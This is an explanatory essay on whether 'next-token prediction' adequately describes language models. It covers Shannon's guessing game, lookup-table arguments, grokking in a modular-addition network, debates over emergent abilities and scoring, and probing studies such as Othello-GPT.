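The loss formula takes only probabilities from the network, so two networks that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one retrieves them from memory and the other works them out. Developers indirectly influence how a network arrives at its probabilities, through its design, the data and various settings, but nobody specifies the method.

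The word "next" can mislead. The LessWrong post *Next token prediction is a misleading term* points out that a network's calculations on one token also feed into its predictions of all later tokens, and that training adjusts those calculations to improve all of these predictions together. What the network computes when it processes "detective" on the first page of a story may help it predict a name on the last page.

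### Shannon's guessing game

People can also predict text. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and gave the correct letter after each mistake. The subject guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69 percent.

In a second version, the subject guessed each letter repeatedly until it was right. The passage began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The "r" of "reverse" took 15 guesses and the "v" took 17, but after the "m" of "motorcycle" the subject guessed each of the next four letters on the first try. Over the whole passage, 79 of 102 first guesses were correct.

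Shannon, who founded information theory, thought the game worked because anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics, including familiarity with its words, idioms, clichés and grammar. Knowledge of the world also helps. Someone who knows which vehicles have no reverse gear has an advantage in guessing "motorcycle" over someone who knows only how often each letter occurs.

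He also measured how much the preceding text helps. With no preceding letters, the best first guess is a space, which is right about 18 percent of the time. With 100 letters known, his subject's first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases. Shannon estimated the remaining uncertainty at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, it would be 4.76 bits.

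Shannon's subjects only ranked their guesses, whereas a language model has to give probabilities. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978), Cover and King came closer to this by having people bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. A player who stakes a share b of their money on the correct symbol ends the round with 27b times as much. The logarithm of the player's final winnings is therefore a constant plus the sum of the logarithms of these shares. Language models are trained to maximize the same kind of sum, with probabilities in place of shares.

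### Why a lookup table is not enough

Shannon noted that a complete list of best guesses, one for every possible run of preceding letters, could replace the person guessing the next letter in his experiment. If language models were such lists, "it just looks up the next word" would be a fair summary.

A table of next-token probabilities for every possible context would be far too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of only ten tokens, it needs 50,000¹⁰ rows, or about 10⁴⁷, each holding 50,000 probabilities. Ten trillion tokens of training text could fill at most one row in 10³⁴. Current models often work with contexts of tens of thousands of tokens.

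Most of those rows would be gibberish, so the number exaggerates the difficulty. Shannon's estimate gives a rough count of the sensible rows. At his lowest figure, 0.6 bits per letter, each extra letter multiplies the number of likely passages by about 1.5. He put the average English word at 4.5 letters, so fifty words with their spaces come to about 275 symbols. That gives about 5 × 10⁴⁹ likely fifty-word passages, and no body of text could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

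A table that uses only the last two tokens to predict the next one needs 2.5 billion rows, which is feasible. But after "She put the kettle on the", it would look up only "on the", so the kettle would not affect its prediction. A modern network does much better on text it was not trained on. It memorises some passages, but to do well on new ones it has to calculate probabilities from regularities in its training data. Those regularities may be deep or shallow, and we can't tell which from the size of the table.

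Ned Block's imaginary machine, Blockhead, is a lookup table without these practical limits. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined that programmers had listed every possible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour, in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one, and types the reply it contains. Each time the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that matches everything so far and types the next reply from it.

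Block concluded that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He was attacking the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block argued that Blockhead has this capacity but no thought or reason, so intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He accepted that an intelligent system could work differently from people. If Martians behaved like us but processed information quite differently, he wrote, denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism".

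The verdict on Blockhead is less obvious than it seems. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, asks how its lookup table was filled in. Software might have produced the table automatically by transforming a program that models a human mind. The table would then be an optimised version of that program, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence.

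Whoever is right, Blockhead does not support the claim that a machine cannot do something, since it holds the conversation perfectly for its allotted hour. The example is a reason not to infer thought from good answers alone. This reason has less force for real machines, because any table people could build has gaps, and a tester can look for them by asking questions nobody could have stored. Answering many such questions correctly is strong evidence that a system is not just looking up answers, though it may still use another method that fails elsewhere.

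### A small network that learned to add

We can watch a network change from memorising to calculating in an experiment by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small transformers to add modulo 113, which means that sums wrap around after 112, like hours on a clock. So 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. (The eight-bit calculator that showed 44 for 200 + 100 was adding modulo 256.)

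Each example was two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the network had to predict the next token, which was the answer. The researchers trained the network on a random 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

The network soon memorised the right answer for every pair in the training set, but it still did badly on pairs it had not seen. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

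Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights to find out how the trained network was adding. They found that it used rotations around a circle:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. If we divide a circle into 113 equal steps of 3.19 degrees, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees.
2. It combines the two positions using rules from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The angles in our example add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees. That is the position of 37.
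3. For each possible answer, it calculates the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 for the correct answer and smaller for all the others.

With only this circle, the network could barely distinguish 37 from 38, because the cosine for 38 is 0.998. It uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart. Adding the cosines from all five with equal weight gives 37 a score of 5 and 38 a score of about −2.

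The researchers tested this account by intervening in the network. They could closely approximate 433 of its 512 neurons with a short formula in the sines and cosines of one circle. When they replaced those neurons' activity with the formula's values, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3 percent. Removing any one of the five circles from the output raised the loss significantly. Keeping only the five circles lowered it by 70 percent, so the rest was mostly noise. When they removed from the neurons' activity the ten combinations that carry a sine and a cosine for each circle, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for guessing at random among 113 answers.

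They could also measure how much of the method was present at earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric method gradually formed while performance on new pairs stayed poor. From then until about epoch 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and its performance on new pairs suddenly improved.

The researchers attribute this mainly to weight decay, a common training setting that pushes weights towards zero. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the trigonometric method does. Without weight decay or similar pressure, their networks never generalised on this task. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes the process in terms of a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and hypothesises that only these two matter much to the loss on modular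 addition.

The network had the same design and training objective at epoch 1,400 and epoch 14,000, and it answered its training questions correctly both times. "It just predicts the token after the equals sign" was equally true at both points, but only the later network could add pairs of numbers it had not seen together. We therefore cannot tell from the training task alone which ability a network has. This should trouble enthusiasts as much as sceptics, because a network that had only memorised the answers met the objective for thousands of epochs.

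This tiny network has one layer and a little over 200,000 weights, compared with many billions in a commercial model, and was trained on nearly a third of the 12,769 possible sums. The researchers note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use many more circuits for harder tasks. The experiment proves that training on prediction *can* produce a general method, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens when a large model is trained on internet text.

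Later studies both support and complicate the finding. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found trigonometric methods in a network that does modular addition on images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn quite different mechanisms for the same task.

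Multiplication looked like an exception for a while, because researchers who searched for a few circles found a mixture of all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they were using the wrong mathematical tool. Modulo a prime number, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5 (12 − 7 = 5). In these terms, the network again adds on circles.

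### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text may take more ability than producing it. He was disputing the common argument that language models cannot become more capable than the people who wrote their training text, because they learn to imitate it.

He gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer can choose 83 and 89, multiply them, and write "7,387, 83, 89". A reader who has to predict what comes after "7,387" must factor it, which is harder than multiplying.

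Much ordinary writing is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what they observed, whereas a predictor has to know enough about the subject to expect the outcome. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the hypothetical example of doctors who record what patients with a new disease tell them and what happens next, without understanding the disease. Someone trying to predict the notes would do better after working out what causes the disease.

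Yudkowsky applies this to human error too. A person makes a mistake without effort, but an observer must know them very well to predict which mistake they will make. An observer who imitates the person by making the same mistakes on purpose is not necessarily as prone to error.

Yudkowsky went on to call it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a harder task than being a human. Readers objected in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One pointed out that brains also predict their sensory signals, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to compare perfect performance at the two tasks, but to answer people who think that learning from human text cannot produce abilities beyond those of the writers. The objection does not refute this narrower claim, because the loss on "83" keeps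 falling as the network gets better at factoring, and nothing in the formula stops it from falling once the network factors as well as the person who made the list.

A thought experiment about evolution shows how such abilities might build up. A hundred thousand chimpanzees live in complete isolation. As adults, they see unfinished passages from the internet and have to choose the next word. The best 1 percent become the parents of the next generation, and this continues for a trillion years. At first, a mutation that makes a chimpanzee choose "the" very often would spread. Later mutations might complete "from time to" with "time", or "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After these easy gains, further advantages would come from grammar, drawing inferences, and knowing what the writers knew and wanted. The descendants might understand a great deal about people they had never met.

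We should not take the story's details seriously, because evolution does not change a species the way training adjusts weights. The story does show that choosing words in isolation is compatible with learning about the world they describe. It does not show that the chimpanzees would learn this, since we could just as easily imagine them stuck forever on "the".

### From "would help" to "is learned"

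These examples all show that some piece of knowledge would lower the loss, but not that a network will acquire it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected more generally that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function rewards.

Rewarding an ability does not guarantee that training will produce it. For example, some web pages explain encryption using products of primes hundreds of digits long, and a perfect predictor of those pages would have to factor the products. The training formula rewards this ability even though nobody knows a practical way to do the factoring on an ordinary computer.

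A network may not learn an ability within its reach if doing so would lower the loss too little. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication, and that learning to multiply would raise its probability from 0.1 to 1. This would lower the average loss by 2.3 millionths. If the network instead learned to raise the probability of 5 percent of all tokens by a relative 1 percent, the loss would fall by about 500 millionths, more than 200 times as much. A network with limited capacity and training time will tend to improve on common things first. Learning to multiply would still lower the loss, however, and that gain may matter more in a larger network that has already learned the common patterns.

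A simpler method may also work well enough. The modular-addition network first memorised answers and only later learned to calculate them, and without pressure to keep its weights small it would have kept relying on memorisation. In ordinary text, a rule of thumb that is right nine times in ten can leave little to gain from learning the real rule, and the remaining errors can be quite predictable, as a later section explains.

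Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that human text sets a ceiling on a model's abilities, but it only weakly supports a forecast that a particular model will exceed that ceiling. Such a forecast needs direct evidence, of the kind researchers have gathered from models trained on board games and from large language models.

### When "next-token predictor" is the wrong place to stop

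Post-training changes the objective. Developers reward whole answers that people or automatic checks approve of, instead of scoring each token against an existing text. In The Argument, Kelsey Piper argues that this makes the phrase "just predicting the next word" false. As one example, she points out that a chatbot will write very surprising but grammatical text on request, and asks how a machine that could only produce the most likely word would do that. A critic can reply that surprising text is the likely response to such a request, so the example does not refute the phrase as a description of the output step. Piper suggests describing chatbots as machines that interpret text and find the response their creators would most approve of.

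Besides comparing Play-Doh with WD-40, which also relies on post-training, *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, by Grzankowski and colleagues, compares its title phrase with the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins later popularised. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. Grzankowski and colleagues think the view appeals to people because it explains how organisms get built, which people can easily mistake for explaining everything about them. Likewise, saying that a chatbot just adds one token after another explains how it assembles a paragraph, but not why that paragraph is a sensible answer.

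They regard the gene's-eye view as inadequate because selection also acts on larger units. Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that spread by copying themselves even when this damages the rest of the genome. To explain why genomes still work, biologists have to consider selection on the genome as a whole. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, such as genes, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose success or failure determines which genes get copied. In the analogy, tokens resemble replicators, and sentences and paragraphs resemble interactors.

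The analogy fits post-training better than pretraining. A reward for a whole answer acts on the larger unit, much as the survival of an organism does. Pretraining scores each token separately, by comparing the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next. Grzankowski and colleagues also describe pretraining as reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out a response and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds, but the network does not try anything out in pretraining.

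They call LLMs "token network mapping devices" as well as next-token predictors, because attention lets a model use the relations among many earlier tokens. They say that a program that looked only at the previous token might deserve to be called a mere next-token predictor. A critic can reply that a program that uses the whole context is still predicting the next token. But this makes the label so broad that we can't learn from it what a program can do.

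## Emergence and "more is different"

People who object to "it's just statistics" often say that abilities "emerge" in large models, meaning roughly that a large enough system can have properties that none of its parts has. Physicists and philosophers used the word long before language models existed, and machine-learning researchers have since given it a different meaning.

The physicist Philip Anderson wrote the classic defence of the idea, with solids and molecules in mind, in *More Is Different* (1972). He was answering colleagues who thought that only the search for new laws of nature was fundamental research, because everyone else merely applied those laws. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws. But he argued that being able to reduce a thing to its parts and the laws they obey does not mean we can reconstruct it from them, and that often we cannot.

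One of Anderson's examples is the ammonia molecule, which has three hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. Chemists draw it as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top, which makes its electric charge lopsided. This puzzled Anderson when he was a graduate student, because a professor was proving in lectures that nothing in a steady state has a lopsided charge. The chemists and the professor were both right. The nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogens and back about 30 billion times a second, so the steady state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its mirror image.

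Larger molecules flip more slowly or not at all. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy as ammonia, flips at a tenth of the rate, and nobody had seen phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flip at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip, and those that living things make all spiral the same way. So a sugar molecule can be left- or right-handed even though it is made of particles that obey left-right symmetric laws. Because the laws are symmetric, though, chemists who make sugar from scratch get, on average, as many left-handed molecules as right-handed ones.

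Even experts can take decades to work out the consequences of known laws. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, in which some very cold materials carry electric current without resistance, 30 years before anyone explained it. Anderson also arranged the sciences in order, from particle physics up to psychology and the social sciences. The things each science studies obey the laws of the one below, but he denied that any science is "just applied" physics, chemistry or biology. He complained that some molecular biologists wanted to reduce everything about people, from the common cold to the religious instinct, to "only" chemistry.

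Anderson did not object to explaining things by their parts, and he praised the reduction of genetics to biochemistry. He also warned that there may be no useful parallel between the simple cases in physics and the complexity of living things and cultures. His logical point is about what follows from knowing a system's parts, so it also applies to neural networks. But his example of the ammonia molecule is not evidence about what a particular network will do.

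### Weak and strong emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it can't be deduced from low-level truths, even in principle. He calls it weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the low-level principles. The physics blog Backreaction (2020) illustrates weak emergence with electrical conductivity. A single electron has no conductivity, but physicists can in principle derive the conductivity of a piece of metal by calculating how particles form atoms and materials. Combining these accounts, a weakly emergent property is one we could derive in principle but would not expect in practice. Whether a property is unexpected depends on the observer, though, and conductivity no longer surprises physicists.

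A chatbot's abilities are emergent only in the weak sense. Someone with a copy of the weights, unlimited paper and unlimited time could calculate every probability the model produces. If the model translated a contract, these calculations would account for each word of the translation without anything further.

Weak emergence is enough to answer "just statistics", because an ability may follow from details that the short description leaves out, mainly the values of the weights, and nobody can tell that it does without doing the calculation. Relying on strong emergence would weaken the reply. Its defenders would have to deny that the arithmetic fixes the probabilities, and anyone can check that it does by running the program. They would also have to answer Kim's causal exclusion argument. Strong emergence comes up mostly in debates about consciousness, which Chalmers considers the one clear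 example of it. Even if he is right, a model's answers would still follow from its arithmetic.

### Abilities that appear with scale

Machine-learning researchers began to use "emergence" for something they could measure. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They borrowed from Anderson's essay the general idea that a change in quantity can bring a change in quality. On their graphs, performance on a task stays close to random guessing as models grow, then climbs well above it beyond a certain size.

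One arithmetic test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On three-digit addition alone, a model with 6 billion weights scored 1 percent, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

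Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when it saw one worked example first. Its developers suggested that its architecture or its training on next-token prediction might be the reason, and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without that change. GPT-3's developers had been cautious and, unlike most people who say "it just predicts the next word", were trying to explain a failed test, but next-token prediction was still the wrong explanation.

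The size at which an ability appears also varies between families of models. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, had scored at about chance, perhaps because PaLM had better training data or a different design. Wei and colleagues therefore did not claim that any ability requires a particular number of weights.

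### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), traced many of these jumps to the way researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of a completely right answer is p¹⁰. If p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as models get bigger, p¹⁰ rises from about 0.001 to about 0.35, and most of that increase comes after p passes 0.8.

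| Chance that each token is right | Average number of right tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% | under 0.01% |

Each step adds one right token, but the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero for the first few steps and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would probably score zero and appear to have no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that a model's mistakes are not independent, and they use the formula only as an approximation. In a long addition, for example, a forgotten carry makes the next digit wrong.

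They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by counting the tokens to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance under exact scoring.

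Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact scoring can hide gradual progress. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the usual multiple-choice score is also all-or-nothing, because a model gets full marks if it gives the right option the highest probability and no marks otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.40 to 0.49 leaves the score at zero, while raising it to 0.51 earns full marks. When they rescored LaMDA's answers by the squared gap between that probability and 1, its jumps disappeared too.

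More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of these two scoring rules. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer calls such rules "very harsh judges". His team also deliberately produced jumps in small image-reconstruction networks by counting a reconstruction as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff. The choice of scoring rule can therefore make gradual progress look sudden, in language models or elsewhere.

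### What the "mirage" leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues use the word "mirage" in their title to describe the suddenness. The model in the bottom row of the table gets the whole answer right about a third of the time, and the model in the top row almost never does, however you graph the results. They say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Jason Wei has also defended the all-or-nothing scores, arguing that they measure what people care about in real tasks. For example, a computer program with one wrong token may not run. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) report this defence in *Position* and answer that the jump is then a property of the score, and that very simple models show it too. Both the defence and the answer seem right. The jump is not evidence of anything special about language models, but a person who needs a working program still gets one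 from the larger model and not from the smaller one.

The scoring matters for forecasting. Safety researchers worry that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, researchers who track it can anticipate the ability, provided that someone thought to test for it. Wei doubts that this works in general, because some results are predictable from models a thousand times smaller while others are unpredictable even from models half the size. Rogers and Luccioni point out that his example of good predictability comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers knew the test in advance and designed their training to be predictable. They add that researchers have compared too few model sizes to say whether a rise is sharp. The common sizes were 13, 70 and over 150 billion weights, with nothing in between.

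In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) still describe the sharpness of the jumps as controversial and cite studies on each side. In lecture slides from that September, Rogers (2025) presented the sharpness as a product of the scoring and reported a survey of 220 language researchers and PhD students, most of whom did not believe in emergence. The survey is hard to interpret because most respondents took the word to mean something like generalisation rather than a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to. In their 2026 survey of the field, Millière and Buckner no longer treated sharpness as the main issue. They called the appeal to emergence debatable because researchers can often trace an ability back to the training data.

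### What a claim of emergence should show

Krakauer and his co-authors want to return to the physicists' meaning of emergence, in which a system becomes organised so that a shorter description can predict it without the small details. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking molecules. The change in organisation does not have to be sudden. Anyone claiming emergence in a language model should identify a few higher-level variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights.

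Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

1. **Scaling:** adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and a new description then fits it.
3. **Compression:** the system uses compressed internal representations to work better or more cheaply.
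4. **Novel bases:** it finds a new "alphabet" of basic elements for recording regularities.
5. **Generalisation:** what it gained on one task helps it with different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues do not accept a language model's impressive behaviour alone as evidence of emergence, because the training text may simply have supplied the ability. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, and the complicated patterns of a flowing river come from their interactions, which the paper calls "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because it takes in an enormous body of human writing and training adjusts every weight separately. They compare a sudden improvement in a model to an ordinary program that works only once a programmer has written its last part, which nobody would call emergent.

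Krakauer and colleagues' standard requires researchers to look inside the network. The modular-addition network described earlier, which abruptly began to succeed on new sums, comes close to meeting it, because a few circles account for most of what the network does. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for large language models incomplete, whether claims of emergence rest on sudden jumps in performance, on abilities nobody specifically trained for, or on internal models of the world.

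A model can fail this standard and still be very capable. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this, using calculators as their example. Engineers designed a calculator's methods, so its skill at arithmetic is not emergent, yet it has long exceeded ours. Krakauer and colleagues expect many abilities of language models to exceed human ones in the same way, but they doubt that the models have emergent *intelligence*, by which they mean solving a wide range of problems with a few compact, reusable ideas and little effort. They argue that a gifted mathematician is not a vast collection of calculators. Someone could object that this definition makes efficiency part of intelligence, so a system that solved every problem by brute force would not qualify. An employer or a safety researcher would still care about such a system.

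### Abilities that were in the data

People often call an ability emergent if a model has it without explicit training. Anna Rogers, a computational linguist, and her co-author Luccioni distinguish two meanings of this. The first is that the training data contained nothing the ability could have come from. Nobody has shown this for any ability, they argue, because companies keep their data secret and researchers have no good method for tracing an output to its sources, even when the data are public. The second is only that the developers did not know what the data contained, in which case, they write, training a language model is an expensive way to find out what is on the internet. Their example is the plausible but often illegal chess moves ChatGPT made in 2023, which are unsurprising given how many records of chess games are online.

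Rogers's lecture includes a good test case, a model that can translate French. She asks whether we would call this ability emergent if the training data contained no French texts alongside their translations. Should we also require that it contained no translated word lists, or no word lists at all? If we exclude all French, it is hard to see how any system could learn to translate it. We should expect fewer abilities to count as emergent under stricter definitions.

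New test questions do not remove the doubt, since they may closely resemble something in the training data. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding that about 30 percent of the questions in three popular tests had near-duplicates in those tests' own training sets, which are much smaller than a language model's. In a later dispute, researchers reported that language models playing a "naming game", in which players try to settle on the same name for something, spontaneously develop shared conventions, as human groups do. Barrie and Tornberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, argue that the models recognised the game and reproduced conventions from their training text.

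These doubts concern where an ability comes from. A model that learned chess from records of games plays no worse for having learned it that way. Rogers's point matters more for predicting how a model will do on something new, because an ability that depends on similar training examples is likely to fail where such examples are rare. It also counts against the argument, which she criticises in *A sanity check on emergent properties*, that models are dangerous because they develop abilities that go beyond their training data.

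Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "emergence". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that emergence is the rule in deep learning, because programmers specify how a network learns and only later discover what it can do. Rogers asks whether we can just call this process "machine learning", but under either name the programmers' instructions are a poor guide to what the network will be able to do.

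Calling abilities emergent is no reason to expect a particular ability to appear. Wei and colleagues called the tasks that models could not yet do "prime candidates for future emergence", a description that fits every task anyone has failed to automate. They also warned that some abilities may never emerge, and that others may emerge and then stop improving. Conductivity is an emergent property. Copper has it and ordinary glass at room temperature has almost none, although both are made of electrons and nuclei that obey the same laws. Someone has to measure them or do the calculation to find out which one conducts.

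## What has been found inside language models and how it is quoted

People who reject "it's just predicting the next word" often cite experiments in which researchers looked inside a network and found more than a record of which words tend to follow which. Sceptics cite experiments with the opposite result. Both kinds of experiment use two main methods. In probing, researchers record a network's internal activity and train a small separate program, called a probe, to read some fact from it, such as whether a subject is singular or plural. Because a probe may find information that the network never uses, researchers also intervene in the activity, as in the swaps described earlier. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activity made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

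### Boards, streets and orbits

One of the most cited experiments uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves so far therefore doesn't state the discs' current colours, which a player has to work out to know which moves are legal.

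Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves with a legal move. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and the researchers did not give it the rules or tell it that the tokens stood for places on a grid. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent for a copy trained without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games.

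They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe misclassified at least 20 percent of the squares, while a slightly more complex probe misclassified as few as 1.7 percent. On a network with random weights, the complex probe misclassified about 25 percent, so its accuracy on the trained network did not come from the probe alone.

To test whether Othello-GPT used this internal board, the researchers changed the network's activity partway through a game until the probe read one square differently. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing legal moves and extra illegal ones as errors. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game could have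 shown the network what to do on those boards. The probe was trained only to read squares, so the correct moves could not have come from its training either.

A later paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the linear probes had failed because they were looking for black and white discs. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it records each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A black disc is therefore "mine" on black's turn and "theirs" on white's. Its colour depends on both the label and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two gives the right colour in all four cases. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe reads the board well. This partly answers the worry that a complicated mapping can supply the skill it seems to find.

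Similar results have been reported for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, on Othello. They reported up to 99 percent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board, and found that different models had learned similar features.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues reported a more mixed result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York City. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the networks nearly always proposed a turn that a driver could make. A probe could usually read the current intersection from their activity, so by the usual tests the networks had learned the map.

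The researchers then applied a stricter test, which checked whether a network allowed the same ways to continue after two routes to the same intersection, and different ways after routes to different intersections. The networks often failed both parts. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' answers, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them running in impossible directions or passing over other streets. The networks also performed poorly when detours forced them off their chosen routes.

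On the same test, an Othello network trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly. Li and colleagues had seen a similar difference. Their championship network proposed illegal moves 5 percent of the time, and their best probe of it got 9 percent of squares wrong. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games cover only a small part of what the rules allow. Whether a network learns a coherent map therefore depends partly on its training examples.

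In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind its predictions. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits from millions of solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. The orbits follow Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. A network that had already learned something like Newton's law should have needed few examples. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them differed from Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

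Vafa and colleagues draw a comparison with Kepler, who also predicted orbits accurately before Newton explained them. They also trained Othello networks further to reconstruct boards. The reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed the same next moves as the real board. Training on next moves rewards a network for telling apart boards with different legal moves, and much less for recording every disc correctly.

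The street and orbit networks were built for these experiments and, like Othello-GPT, trained on only one kind of data. None of these experiments measures what a commercial chatbot has learned from books, maps and physics lessons.

### Two routes to a sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They built a substitute network out of "features", which are easier to interpret than neurons because each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 6. They traced which features affected which others on a given prompt, then checked their account by changing the matching activity in the original model.

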